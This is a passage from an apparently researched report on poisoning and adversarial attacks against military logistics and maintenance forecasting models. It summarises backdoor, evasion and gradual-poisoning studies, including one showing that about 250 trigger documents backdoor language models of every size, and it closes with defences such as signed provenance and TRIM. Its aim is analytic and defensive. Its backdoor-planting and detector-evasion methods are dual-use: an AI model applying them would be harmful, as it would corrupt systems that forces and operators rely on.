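BackTime's false pattern begins straight after the trigger. In *Beyond Immediate Activation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) encode the starting time in the trigger, so the pattern can begin later and at different times for different variables. In their example, an attacker acts at 18:00 to produce a false forecast of congestion on the detours at 18:30 and on the main road at 19:00. They report that the method outperformed earlier attacks on five public datasets. Used against a supply forecast, the method might leave the coming weeks correct and distort only the period around a planned deployment, but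 they did not test it on supply data.

Forecast errors do harm through the decisions that people or software base on them, so a large error isn't always the most harmful one. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor, GridTroj, that selects false forecasts by how much the resulting decisions would cost. In simulated power grids, software used forecasts of solar and other local generation to schedule batteries and power purchases. The researchers then calculated what each schedule would cost under the true conditions.

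| Model behind the forecasts | Cost above the best possible schedule |
|---|---|
| Clean | 1.3% |
| Poisoned with BackTime | 13.3% |
| Poisoned with GridTroj | 18.5% |

In one comparison, GridTroj changed the forecast less than BackTime did but caused a larger loss. In another simulation, an inflated solar forecast left the batteries with too little charge for the evening, and the grid had to buy power at peak prices.

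The same logic would apply to spares, since a missing pump in the earlier kit example cost 30 times as much as an unused one. An attacker who understood the supply system would aim for small shortages of parts that aircraft cannot fly without, which might not look like an attack.

### Logistics assistants built on language models

Some logistics software uses a language model to answer questions in ordinary language, drawing on manuals, repair notes and stock records. The model has learned from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public internet. It once seemed that an attacker would have to control a certain share of that text, which would make larger models harder to poison.

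In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published experiments that contradict this assumption. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and mixed in documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. About 250 such documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest model needed no more of these documents than the smallest, even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much text.

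This differs from the flying-hours example, where every additional genuine record dilutes the false one. A likely reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to change how the model responds to the trigger.

Gibberish is also easy to notice. The study left open whether 250 documents would be enough for much larger models, or for more complex behaviour such as planting flaws in computer code. It did not test logistics assistants or models that forecast quantities, so 250 is not a threshold for poisoning a demand forecast.

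### Why retraining gives an attacker more chances

Jagielski and colleagues argued that poisoning becomes easier when developers have to update models regularly with new data. An attacker can poison a model that is trained once only before that training, but has 12 opportunities a year if the model is retrained every month. Suppose checks on incoming data miss a batch of false records 5 per cent of the time. Over 24 monthly attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71 per cent. The real chance is probably lower, because a check that catches one false batch is likely to catch similar ones, and the first discovery would make staff more alert.

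An attacker could avoid sudden changes by falsifying the data gradually. If someone lowered the recorded demand by a further 2 per cent every month while true demand stayed constant, the newest records would be about 22 per cent too low after a year, though no month would differ from the previous one by more than 2 per cent. A model trained on the latest 12 months would then forecast demand about 12 per cent too low. If the attacker kept the understatement at 22 per cent for another year, the forecast would also be about 22 per cent too low. The supply office would see what looked like a gradual fall in demand.

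Retraining can also help the defender, because false records lose influence as genuine ones accumulate. In the flying-hours example, ten more genuine records like the first ten would bring the poisoned forecast back up from 15.9 parts to 17.7. If the developers train only on recent data, the false record eventually drops out.

The damage from a false record may outlast the record itself. If a buyer orders 16 parts because of a poisoned forecast and the squadron needs 20, the warehouse can issue only 16. A system that logs parts issued instead of parts requested will then store 16 as the demand for 1,000 flying hours. The next model will learn from that entry, even though nobody falsified it.

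## False sensor readings and the models that rely on them

An attacker who cannot access the training records may still be able to alter the readings that a finished model receives. This is called an evasion attack, and it can hide a failure or raise a false alarm. In the earlier fuel-pump example, mechanics replace a pump when its forecast chance of failure exceeds 15 per cent. If a false reading lowers a worn pump's forecast from 20 to 10 per cent, the pump stays in the aircraft, and a breakdown away from base costs $100,000. If a false reading raises a sound pump's forecast from 10 to 20 per cent, mechanics replace it unnecessarily at a cost of $15,000. A hidden failure costs more than a false alarm, but repeated false alarms use up spares and give mechanics a reason to ignore the software.

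Researchers have tested such attacks on simulated, laboratory and civilian data. There appears to be no published test on a military maintenance system.

Wildly wrong readings are easy to reject, so most of this research concerns small changes. Suppose a model forecasts a part's remaining life from 20 readings, and a 1 per cent change in any one of them moves the forecast by 5 hours. Random errors of 1 per cent in all 20 would partly cancel out and typically move the forecast by about 22 hours (5 × √20). An attacker who knows how each reading affects the forecast can choose 20 errors that all move it in the same direction, for a total of 100 hours.

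### Three sensors on a simulated engine

In *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning*, Mode, Calyam and Hoque (2019) altered readings from the simulated C-MAPSS engines. They trained three types of neural network to predict how many cycles an engine had left. A convolutional neural network (CNN) detects short patterns in a stretch of readings. Long short-term memory (LSTM) and gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks process the readings in order and retain information from earlier ones.

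The researchers changed 3 of the 21 sensors from cycle 130, roughly when they assumed wear would begin. They added either a constant 0.02 per cent or a varying 0.01 to 0.05 per cent. Every altered value stayed within the sensor's permitted range, so a simple range check would have accepted it. Only 37 engines had records long enough to include. The table gives the root mean squared error in cycles.

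| Attack | CNN | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.50 | 5.36 |
| 20 cycles, constant change | 31.46 | 17.64 |
| 20 cycles, varying change | 46.91 | 19.30 |
| Rest of the record, constant change | 85.07 | 35.38 |
| Rest of the record, varying change | 139.15 | 43.8 |

The LSTM's error was 6.09 cycles without an attack, and the researchers show its errors under attack only in charts. At worst, the CNN's error grew more than 18-fold and the GRU's about 8-fold. (The paper's discussion swaps the CNN's ratios for the long and short attacks, so the figures here come from its results.)

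These errors do not show whether the forecasts became too long or too short. For one engine the researchers plotted, the GRU and LSTM forecasts jumped to around 200 cycles while the true remaining life was falling below 100. Maintainers who believed the forecast might postpone urgent work. But an engine's remaining life does not suddenly double without a repair, so the forecast would look suspicious even though each reading looked normal. Mode and colleagues acknowledge that the CNN's even larger jump would probably prompt someone to look for a fault.

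The 20-cycle attack disturbed that engine's forecast for more than 45 cycles. This is probably because each forecast uses a long stretch of past readings, 80 cycles for the GRU, so false readings stay in the input after the attack ends.

The varying change did more damage than the constant one, but it was probably also larger, averaging 0.03 per cent if the values were evenly spread, so the experiment can't show that variation itself matters. The effect is also surprisingly large, since 0.05 per cent of 640 degrees is only about a third of a degree and the simulated readings already contain noise. A steady bias does not average out over 80 cycles as noise does, which may explain part of the effect, but the researchers do not compare their changes with the noise. They published their code, so others can check. Until someone does, the result is better evidence that a forecast can be fragile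 than that a third of a degree would mislead a model of a real engine.

Mode and colleagues also compared four GRUs that used different lengths of history. The version that used 80 cycles was the most accurate without an attack. The one that used 70 was slightly less accurate, with an error of 6.89, but was least affected by the attacks. Four versions are too few to establish a rule, but a buyer who looked only at accuracy on clean data would have picked the 80-cycle version, even though the attacks affected it more.

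### Twelve features of a bearing's vibration

Habibollahi Najaf Abadi (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities*, attacked models that diagnose existing faults instead of forecasting remaining life. The data came from a laboratory motor at Case Western Reserve University, with bearings that experimenters had damaged on purpose. Software calculated 12 features, such as the peak and the average, from each tenth of a second of vibration. The models used these features to label the bearing as healthy or as having a fault in a ball, the inner ring or the outer ring.

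The imagined attacker knew the 12 features and had similar training data, but did not know which algorithm the maintenance system used. The attacker therefore trained a separate neural network and altered the features to cause errors in that, using the fast gradient sign method:

x* = x + ε × sign(∇J)

Here x is the original set of features, J is the network's error, and the gradient ∇J measures how the error responds to a small change in each feature. The method moves every feature by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the error. It uses the gradient to line up these changes, as all 20 errors were lined up in the earlier example.

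The attack works on an unknown model only if data altered to fool one model also fool another. Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, had found that this often happens with neural networks trained on C-MAPSS. The bearing study tested other kinds of model and scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall. For the label "healthy", precision is the share of bearings with that label that are healthy, and recall is the share of healthy bearings that receive it.

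F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect score is 1. The table shows six of the seven models attacked, at the largest perturbation, ε = 0.05.

| Model | F1 without an attack | F1 under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (compares a case with the most similar past ones) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Support vector machine with curved boundaries | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Small neural network | 1 | 0.95 |
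| Decision tree | 1 | 0.91 |
| Random forest (many decision trees voting) | 1 | 0.83 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis (uses each class's average and spread) | 0.96 | 0.52 |

The attack carried over well to some models and hardly at all to others. The nearest-neighbours model withstood changes designed against a neural network, but the study did not test changes designed against nearest neighbours itself. The near-perfect scores without an attack may be partly due to leakage, if slices of the same recordings ended up in both the training and test data.

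A single score does not show what kinds of mistakes a model makes. At a smaller perturbation of 0.03, the random forest classified 498 of 658 healthy samples as having a ball fault, but only 3 of 3,693 faulty samples as healthy. The attack therefore caused many false alarms and almost no missed failures. For the label "healthy", precision was still 98 per cent (160 of 163), but recall was 24 per cent (160 of 658), which gives an F1 of 0.39. In another 178 errors, the model confused an inner-ring fault with an outer-ring one, which might matter little to a mechanic who replaces the whole bearing.

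In the same test, the small neural network missed four faults and the decision tree missed one, and neither raised a false alarm. The attack was designed to cause any kind of error, so these results don't show that faults are hard to hide. An attack aimed at making faulty bearings look healthy might hide more of them, but Habibollahi Najaf Abadi did not try one.

### From altered numbers to altered signals

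Both experiments changed numbers in a data file. This is a particular problem for the bearing study because its 12 features all come from the same vibration and depend on one another. For instance, the crest factor is the peak divided by the root mean square (RMS), a measure of the vibration's overall strength. A vibration with a peak of 6 and an RMS of 2 must have a crest factor of 3. The fast gradient sign method changes each feature without preserving these relationships, so some of the altered cases may describe a vibration that cannot exist.

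An attacker could avoid this problem by changing the features after the software has calculated them. But someone with that much access might also be able to change the diagnosis directly.

Attackers can physically interfere with sensors in other devices. *Injected and Delivered* (2018) examined how sound can disturb the small motion sensors in consumer products, and *Siren Song* (2025) reported successful attacks on the accelerometers in extended-reality headsets. It is easier to make a sensor give a false reading than to control what that reading is. The survey *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) lists as an open question whether sound can control such sensors precisely in all three directions at once, or for long periods. The attack on the simulated engines needed small, steady changes in three sensors over many flights. None of the three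 papers tested sensors used for maintenance.

### Attacks published in 2025 and 2026

The most relevant recent study, *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026), attacked a life-prediction model as part of testing a defence. It added one fixed, calculated pattern of small changes to the readings of every simulated engine in a C-MAPSS subset with a single operating condition. This shifted forecasts by 65 cycles on average and turned 70 per cent of healthy cases into calls for immediate maintenance. On a subset with six operating conditions, a pattern fitted to that subset's own model did this to only 5 per cent of healthy cases. Because the results vary so much within one simulator, they are a poor basis for predicting the effect on a real engine.

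False alarms were easier to cause than hidden failures. Small changes to the readings could typically lower the forecast of an engine's remaining life by up to 67 cycles but raise it by only about 9. Part of the difference may arise because the model treats any remaining life above 125 cycles as 125, which leaves a healthy engine's forecast little room to rise. For engines within 25 cycles of failure, even an idealised attacker could make at most 22 per cent of cases look safe enough to need no action. For the engine that Mode and colleagues plotted, the attack raised the forecast instead, so the likelier direction of error seems to depend on the model and the method of attack.

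Arunkumar and colleagues also used real records from an air compressor on the Porto metro, which included two failures. They calculated that if the only safeguard were a fixed range for the forecast, an attacker could trigger a false alarm in 99.8 per cent of healthy cases and hide half of the cases near failure. These figures measure what the safeguard would allow; the researchers did not alter the compressor's readings to show that an attacker could produce those forecasts.

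*Cyber-Resilient Fault Diagnosis Methodology in Inverter-Based Resource-Dominated Microgrids with Single-Point Measurement* (2025) tested a model that finds faults in small power grids against four kinds of falsified measurement, but all 5,600 samples came from a simulation. According to *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026), only about 24 per cent of the data in recent research on remaining useful life comes from equipment in service.

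The newer studies test more capable attackers but have the same limits as the older studies. The strongest attacker in *ConfGuard* knows the model and the alarm thresholds. None of these studies traces an attack from a physical sensor on working machinery to a wrong maintenance decision.

### How false readings become training data

False alarms can cause a model to miss real failures later, because developers retrain models on stored readings. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 strongly vibrating pumps failed within 50 hours. Suppose an attacker makes 400 healthy pumps appear to vibrate just as strongly. Mechanics inspect them, find nothing wrong and return them to service, where they keep working. The records now contain 60 failures among 500 pumps listed as strongly vibrating, or 12 per cent, below the 15 per cent threshold for replacement. With a model retrained on those records, a failing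 pump would stay in the aircraft even when its sensor is accurate.

So many false alarms would attract attention. Hiding impending failures can also work against the attacker after retraining. If false readings make worn pumps appear normal and the pumps then fail, the records link normal readings with failure, and the retrained model predicts failure more often for pumps with normal readings.

Developers can discard readings that set off an alarm before they retrain, but an attacker may be able to stay just below the alarm level. Suppose a detector has a baseline vibration of 1.0 and raises an alarm at any reading more than 0.2 above the baseline. Each retraining moves the baseline halfway towards the new readings. A false reading of 1.2 passes and moves the baseline to 1.1, after which 1.3 passes, and so on. After eight retrainings the baseline is 1.8 and a reading of 2.0 passes. With an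 alarm margin of 0.1, it would take 18 retrainings for a reading of 2.0 to pass.

Two studies tested this approach on data from a small water-treatment plant built for research in Singapore. Both used models that detect cyberattacks rather than forecast equipment failure. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tried to make a detector accept ten attacks as normal. They succeeded with weakened versions of four, and with none after they gave the detector more sensors or a stricter alarm threshold. They concluded that such detectors are hard to poison because the plant's physics makes the sensor readings depend on one another.

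Later that year, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) reported less reassuring results. One of its methods succeeded with all seven simulated attacks when the detector examined two time steps at once, and with six when it examined ten or more. The attacker in this test knew everything about the detector, including when it would be retrained. Stricter thresholds again made many attempts fail, and Kravchik and colleagues found that the threshold could have been much lower without causing false alarms. The two studies simulated the attacks differently, which may explain part of the disagreement, but both suggest that a detector with a loose threshold is much easier to poison.

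A defence that relies on past forecasts has a similar weakness. Arunkumar and colleagues compared each new forecast of an engine's remaining life with its recent accepted forecasts, since remaining life should only fall. An idealised attacker still caused false alarms in 64 per cent of healthy cases by shifting the forecast a little at a time, which also shifted the past forecasts used for comparison.

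The water-plant detectors learned only from sensor readings, so an attacker who controlled a sensor could determine what the detectors learned about it. A failure-prediction model also learns from outcomes that mechanics record. An attacker who controls only a vibration sensor cannot make the workshop's records list a broken pump as working, so such a model is probably harder to poison through its sensors alone. This protection is weaker if mechanics replace pumps on the model's advice without inspecting them and developers then count each replacement as a failure.

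## Who could corrupt the data, and how likely it is

False data could reach a model through sensor readings, repair entries and other routes. The danger any one person poses depends on which data they can access and how much they know about the model and the forces that use it.

### Where data and models come in

*Robust and Resilient Logistics Operations in a Degraded Information Environment* (Snyder, Bodine-Baron and colleagues, 2017), a RAND study, examined how the US Air Force could keep working if someone corrupted its logistics data. Logistics models learn from the same kinds of record, though the study did not examine machine learning. The Air Force used hundreds of logistics information systems, nearly all on the military's unclassified network. Many exchanged data with companies whose security the Air Force did not control. Even so, the researchers met many staff who believed their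 systems were almost invulnerable.

The table gives the main entry points in general terms.

| Entry point | Who has access | What could change | What an attacker would need to know | What already limits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and data links | Crews, mechanics, equipment makers, network intruders | Readings from individual machines | Normal readings, and which ones affect the forecast | Range checks, guarded bases, inspection of the part |
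| Repair and supply entries | Mechanics, clerks, supervisors | Fault codes, dates, quantities | How the part usually fails, and which records developers keep | Personal accounts, change logs, workshop paperwork |
| Contractors' systems | Staff of repair firms, data hosts and software developers | Large batches of records, or the model itself | Data formats and the training schedule | Security rules in contracts, access limits, audits |
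| Suppliers' data | Manufacturers and distributors | Expected part lives, prices, delivery times | How buyers use the figures | Comparison with actual part lives, invoices and deliveries |
| Public data | Whoever publishes or relays it | Weather records, market prices | Which source the model uses, and how heavily | A second, independent source |
| Labelling | Staff or software that sort free text into categories | The recorded outcome of many cases | The rules for each category | Spot checks against the original notes |
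| Pretrained models and software packages | Outside developers and hosting sites | The model's behaviour, or the code around it | Which version the developers will use | Approved lists, digital signatures, security scans |

Mechanics could corrupt the data without hacking skills, because entering repairs is their job, and they know which faults matter. But each handles few records. If a fleet's history contains 1,000 pump failures, a mechanic who miscodes five of them lowers the estimated failure rate by 0.5 per cent. If it contains only ten, miscoding five halves the rate. One insider can therefore most easily distort the estimates for parts that rarely fail, and most military parts have sparse records. Change logs discourage tampering by showing who edited what, although Snyder and colleagues warn that a skilled intruder could alter the logs too.

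A contractor may have both the reach and the knowledge that a mechanic or an outside hacker lacks. In *Zero-Day Delivery*, a law student's note on hacking military logistics software, Mohr (2024) counts more than 100,000 companies and subcontractors working for the US Department of Defense, and argues that attackers may target them at least as often as the military's own systems. The companies' contracts require measures such as access control and staff training. Mohr also cites a 2021 *Washington Post* report of Chinese hackers breaking into government agencies and defence contractors, so the concern about access is realistic even where nobody has tampered with a model.

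Labelling is an easily overlooked target. If software sorts mechanics' notes into fault categories, changing one rule could recode thousands of entries in the same direction, which no single mechanic could do. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, lists labelling as a possible target, along with sensors, communication links and data storage.

Outside models and code matter most for software that reads text, since developers rarely build a language model from scratch. A demand forecaster trained only on a force's own records is less exposed, but it still runs on software packages that outsiders wrote. A digital signature confirms that a package is the one its publisher released, but the publisher could be dishonest, or someone could have tampered with the package before it was signed.

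Suppliers' figures and public data are harder to assess, because there appears to be no published experiment on corrupting either in a military forecast. False weather data would matter only to a model that depends heavily on weather, and most armed forces could check it against their own meteorologists' data. Suppliers have a more obvious motive, because a company that sells a part and also estimates how long it lasts will sell more if the estimate is too short. That error would waste money and fill warehouses, whereas an enemy would usually want the estimate to be too long, leaving too few spares.

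### Why logistics might attract an attacker

In April 2024 Jennifer Swanson, the US Army's deputy assistant secretary for data, engineering and software, warned that an enemy might poison the data used to train military AI, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*. She did not think this had happened yet. Her main concern was software that informs battlefield decisions, not logistics in particular. She said the Army had asked about a hundred companies how to develop and update AI securely, and hardly anybody had the answers.

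Hershkovitz (2026) argues in *Data Poisoning Primer*, an April memorandum published by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, that poisoned forecasts could send supplies to the wrong places and distort maintenance schedules. Staff would probably blame the errors on "natural drift", the gradual loss of accuracy that affects most models, so an attacker could wear down a force's readiness over months without any obvious incident.

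Snyder and colleagues also point out that an intruder who quietly corrupts data instead of destroying it may keep access for longer and be harder to identify. Supply data suit this approach because orders for many parts are irregular even in normal times, and war makes them more so. A shipment of F-22 fighter parts to a base with no F-22s might attract attention in peacetime, but during a deployment workers might assume that the aircraft were on their way and that nobody had told them.

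The claim that logistics is less guarded than weapons has some support, since many logistics systems are on the unclassified network and connect to companies. An opinion piece in Small Wars Journal goes further and calls the AI in US defence logistics largely undefended, based on an analogy with Sandworm, the Russian hacking group that attacked Ukraine's power grid. The analogy is a good reason to take patient attackers seriously, but it is not evidence of how well the US military protects its own models.

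### Whether RAND's doubts apply to logistics records

In another RAND study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects from military AI pose less risk than academic research implies. They tested altered inputs, not poisoned training data, on models that analyse photographs, radar images and speech.

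The attacks worked much better on a computer than in the field. When the researchers added calculated patterns to aerial images digitally, their models detected almost nothing. They also printed similar patterns, attached them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. The printed patterns confused the models at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet. To work at realistic distances, they might have to be at least as big as football fields. Cruder methods sometimes worked better than sophisticated ones. Calculated changes to speech recordings cut a model's success at identifying the speaker from 82 to 70 per cent, while lowering the sampling rate cut it to 32 per cent.

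The Jeep experiment provides little evidence about poisoned logistics records. A printed pattern is difficult to make because it has to work on camera from every height and angle. A repair database already consists of codes and numbers, so an attacker who can edit a record does not face that difficulty.

Zhang and colleagues did not assess attacks delivered digitally, because these require breaking into the network, and an intruder who has done that could launch more destructive attacks. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly holds that, for someone who already has access, an ordinary cyberattack on an AI system is often more practical than a mathematically designed one. In logistics, such an intruder might delete orders or redirect shipments rather than mislead a model. Even an accidental wrong entry can do damage. Snyder and colleagues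 describe how a data error sent a valid part for a weapon in service to be demilitarised (made unusable for military purposes).

This objection is strong when the attacker is an intruder with wide access who wants quick results. It is weaker for an insider whose account allows repair entries but not shipping orders, because false repair entries may be their only option. It also doesn't rule out poisoning by a state that values staying hidden more than doing immediate damage. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, attacks on AI. That seems right for outsiders, but keeping intruders off the network does not stop an authorised user from entering false data.

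RAND's point about knowledge applies only in part. In a small image test, an attacker who knew everything about a model cut its accuracy from 73 to 8 per cent, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data cut it to 18 per cent. Jagielski and colleagues also found that poisoning often worked nearly as well when the attacker used substitute data. Knowledge of the logistics is probably harder to acquire: which part would ground an aircraft, how many are in reserve and when staff will next place an order.

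Zhang and colleagues also recommend combining different sensors, because a pattern that fools a camera will not fool a radar. Logistics records can protect a force in a similar way, but only if somebody compares them. Repair entries, records of stock issued by warehouses and suppliers' invoices often sit in separate systems, so an attacker would have to falsify all of them consistently.

Recovering from false data looks harder in logistics than in imagery. False reflections cut the radar model's score from 57 to 32, and retraining it on examples brought the score back to 56. In logistics, supply staff would first have to work out which records were false. Retraining would then correct the forecast, but any parts that had not been ordered because of the earlier errors would still be missing.

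### Effects that are hard to aim and time

Even a successful attack on a forecast may achieve little. The pump in the earlier spares kit fails four times in 30 days on average. If false records made the forecast 20 per cent too low, the planner would expect 3.2 failures and, with the same costs as before, pack seven pumps instead of eight. The chance of running short would more than double, from 2.1 to 5.1 per cent, but in about 97 deployments out of 100 the attack would not change whether there were enough pumps.

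If war doubled the failure rate, the chance of a shortage would rise from 2 to 41 per cent even with no pump missing. The missing pump would then matter more than in an ordinary month, raising the chance to 55 per cent. An attacker could get a more dependable effect by lowering the forecasts for all 200 kinds of part in the kit. If they all had the pump's figures, about ten would run short in an ordinary month instead of four. But the attacker would have to falsify many more records, which would give people more chances to notice.

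Snyder and colleagues suggest comparing how long corrupted data take to harm operations with how long staff take to recover. In their example, an attack stops the supply of parts to a forward base within a day, but the unit's kit lasts another three weeks. Staff need ten days to find and fix the problem, so they finish 12 days before the kit runs out.

A poisoned purchasing forecast causes harm much more slowly. In the earlier example, units used four of a certain part each month, 24 were in reserve and new orders took two years to arrive. If a false forecast makes the buyer order 20 per cent too few, deliveries stay normal for two years because they come from older orders. The reserve then shrinks by 0.8 parts a month and runs out after 30 months. Corrected orders take 24 months to arrive, so staff can prevent a shortage if they notice the error within six months of the first short delivery.

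If the forecast is 50 per cent too low, the reserve lasts only 12 months after deliveries fall. Staff would then have to spot the error a year before the first short delivery, by comparing the force's orders with its consumption. The delay helps an attacker who wants to stay hidden, but in both cases the attack has to begin years before the shortage. Few attackers could know that far ahead when a war would start or whether the force would change its stocks.

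A backdoor might solve the timing problem by waiting for a signal. Mohr imagines one that halves the ammunition sent to US forces in the Indo-Pacific whenever the European command orders 10,000 gallons of fuel. But an order for such a round number could easily occur by chance on a quiet day and expose the attack. To use a rarer signal, the attacker would need a way to produce it. Mohr also expects a person to confirm what logistics software recommends, and that person might question a halved shipment.

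Hershkovitz describes a more worrying possibility, in which the signal that triggers the backdoor is something that occurs only in war, such as a particular kind of radio interference. The attacker would not have to produce the signal, and peacetime tests would never trigger the backdoor. But the backdoor would have to remain in the model until war began, and retraining from scratch only on recent records would remove it unless the attacker kept adding false data.

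### Ordinary errors as a rival explanation

Data can be wrong without an attacker. In the earlier truck example, missing records from deployed vehicles lowered the apparent breakdown rate from 20 to 16 per cent, the same proportional error as in the poisoned pump forecast. Real records can be far worse, as the Army bulldozer data showed, and the Defense Logistics Agency's published forecasts were already 15 per cent too high overall.

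On present evidence, everyday errors probably do more total harm than attacks, because they are certain to occur and affect almost every dataset. Snyder and colleagues note that routine mistakes are largely random and that supply staff have learned to absorb them, so one mistake seldom grows into a major operational problem. An attack is more likely to strike where it would do the most harm, because the attacker could choose the few parts that staff cannot replace quickly.

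To set priorities between ordinary errors and attacks, a commander would need to know how often attacks succeed. If ordinary errors cost a hypothetical fleet $10 million a year and a successful attack would cost it $100 million, attacks would do as much harm on average only if one succeeded every ten years. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how often they do. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* reports that the company found no incidence figure in any analyst or survey source it checked. Vectra AI sells security products and would benefit from an alarming number, so its report of finding none is more believable.

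### No confirmed military case

There appears to be no public confirmation that anyone has poisoned a military logistics or maintenance model.

Researchers have made Google's software mistake a turtle for a rifle and steered a Tesla towards oncoming traffic. In both cases they altered the input to a finished model, not its training data, but a January 2022 article from the U.S. Naval Institute names both among "plenty of real-world examples" of data poisoning.

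Hershkovitz also calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and presents four cases. In 2016, users of Microsoft's Tay chatbot quickly changed its behaviour by what they told it. Changes to Wikipedia and to LAION, a public collection of captioned images, showed how altered material could enter the training data of large models. The Russian-linked Pravda network spread content that language models may later absorb. The fourth case, the warfarin study by Jagielski and colleagues, was an experiment on a public dataset and never affected a patient's dose. These cases support the claim that people can manipulate systems that learn from open sources, but none involves a military supply or maintenance model. A closed repair database would usually be harder for an attacker to reach than a public website.

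The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. Armed forces have reasons to keep a discovered attack secret, and staff may mistake a successful attack for drift. Organisations also struggle to share what they know. CSET (2023), a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on a 2022 workshop, discusses barriers to sharing information about AI vulnerabilities accurately.

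Suppose 20 military models had each run for three years with no publicly known attack, giving 60 model-years. If every attack would have become public, we could say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below about 1 attack per 20 model-years (3 ÷ 60). If only one attack in ten would have become public, the limit rises to about 1 per 2 model-years. These limits come from a hypothetical example and don't estimate the real risk, but they show that a lack of known attacks is weak evidence of safety unless somebody would have noticed an attack and reported it. GAO found that the services generally lacked metrics for judging whether their forecasts were right, so an attack could go unnoticed.

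## Detecting bad data and limiting the damage

Defences against bad data work at different points, from when a mechanic saves an entry to when staff discover that a model has learned from false entries. Most look for anything unusual, whether an attacker or a typing error caused it. Their main weakness in military use is that genuine records from the start of a war are also unusual.

### Signed records

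Provenance is the record of where data came from and how they have changed. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends that developers keep this record in a signed ledger that allows additions but no alterations, and that anyone who revises the data sign the revision.

When a mechanic saves an entry, software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the entry changes. It then signs the hash with the mechanic's secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the entry and that nobody has changed it since. Developers repeat this check before each round of training. If it fails, the NSA advises them to abort training and audit the database.

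Signatures would expose an intruder who later lowered the demand in all ten flying-hours records, even though the change left no outlier. If the ledger numbers its entries, signatures would also expose deletions. If someone steals a clerk's password, developers can use the signatures to find every record from that account and retrain the model without those records.

But a valid signature doesn't make a record true. A mechanic can enter a real failure as a routine removal and sign the record with a valid key, and a failure that nobody enters leaves no gap in the record numbers.

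The main difficulty is managing the signing keys, because someone has to issue, protect and cancel one for every person and device. Sensors are a particular problem. *Security Approaches for Data Provenance in the Internet of Things* (2024), a review, notes that connected devices have limited computing resources and operate in unprotected places. Someone who can tamper with a sensor may be able to make it sign false readings. Old records are another problem, because signing ten years of repair entries today can show only that nobody has changed them since they were signed.

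### Range checks and independent counts

Blake, in *As the U.S. Military Integrates Artificial Intelligence, Data Integrity is Top Priority*, recommends checking the format and range of data wherever it enters or leaves a system. Blake is the chief architect of a data-security company, but the advice is sensible because such checks are easy to run and catch many errors. A range check rejects a negative number of flying hours. A consistency check compares records with one another, and could have caught the 1,224 tank serial numbers in the database of a service that had 397 tanks.

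Neither check catches false data that looks plausible. Zero demand at 1,000 flying hours is within the normal range, as were the altered sensor readings that caused errors in the models of simulated engines. The limits can also reject correct data. If developers take them from peacetime records that never exceed 20 parts, the software will reject a real wartime demand for 40 before a planner sees it. Physical limits are safer for automatic rejection because they hold even in a war. For example, ten aircraft can't fly more than 240 hours in a day.

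A person must review values that are merely unusual. If a monthly check flagged one in a thousand of DLA's five million items and each took ten minutes to review, the reviews would occupy more than five planners full-time, at about 830 hours a month. Planners may not have that time. *Optimal Demand Execution Strategy for the Defense Logistics Agency*, a Naval Postgraduate School study, found that updating aviation forecasts once a month caused recurring staff shortages.

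Independent stock counts can catch false records that look plausible. A warehouse that starts the month with 30 of a part, receives 10 and ends with 20 has issued 20. If the squadron's record shows a demand of zero, the record, the count or both are wrong. A count would also expose the 20 per cent understatement in the flying-hours example, where the altered records add up to 88 parts but the warehouse issued 110. DOD already has some arrangements for counting stock, since its supply manual, DoD (2014), established a joint working group on physical inventory. However, counting takes labour, and staff may have the least time for it during a war. The number of parts issued also differs from the number needed if a squadron keeps some in its own stock.

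A physical model can provide an independent check on sensor readings. Engineers might calculate a pump's expected pressure from its speed and flow, so an attacker would have to falsify several readings consistently to avoid detection. The engineers have to build and maintain such a model for each type of equipment. The model also has to allow for wear, because a failing pump's readings differ from those calculated for a healthy one. A mismatch may therefore indicate either a false reading or a real fault that the sensors are meant to detect.

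There appears to be no published test of how well counts or physical models protect military logistics forecasts from poisoning.

### The TRIM algorithm

Some false records will pass these checks, so researchers have developed training methods that limit their influence. Jagielski and colleagues proposed one called TRIM for linear regression. The developer must specify how many of the N records to treat as false, p, which leaves n = N − p records to keep.

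1. Choose n records at random and fit the model to them.
2. Measure how far each of the N records is from the model's prediction. This distance is the record's residual.
3. Keep the n records with the smallest residuals and fit the model again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model's error on the records it keeps stops changing.

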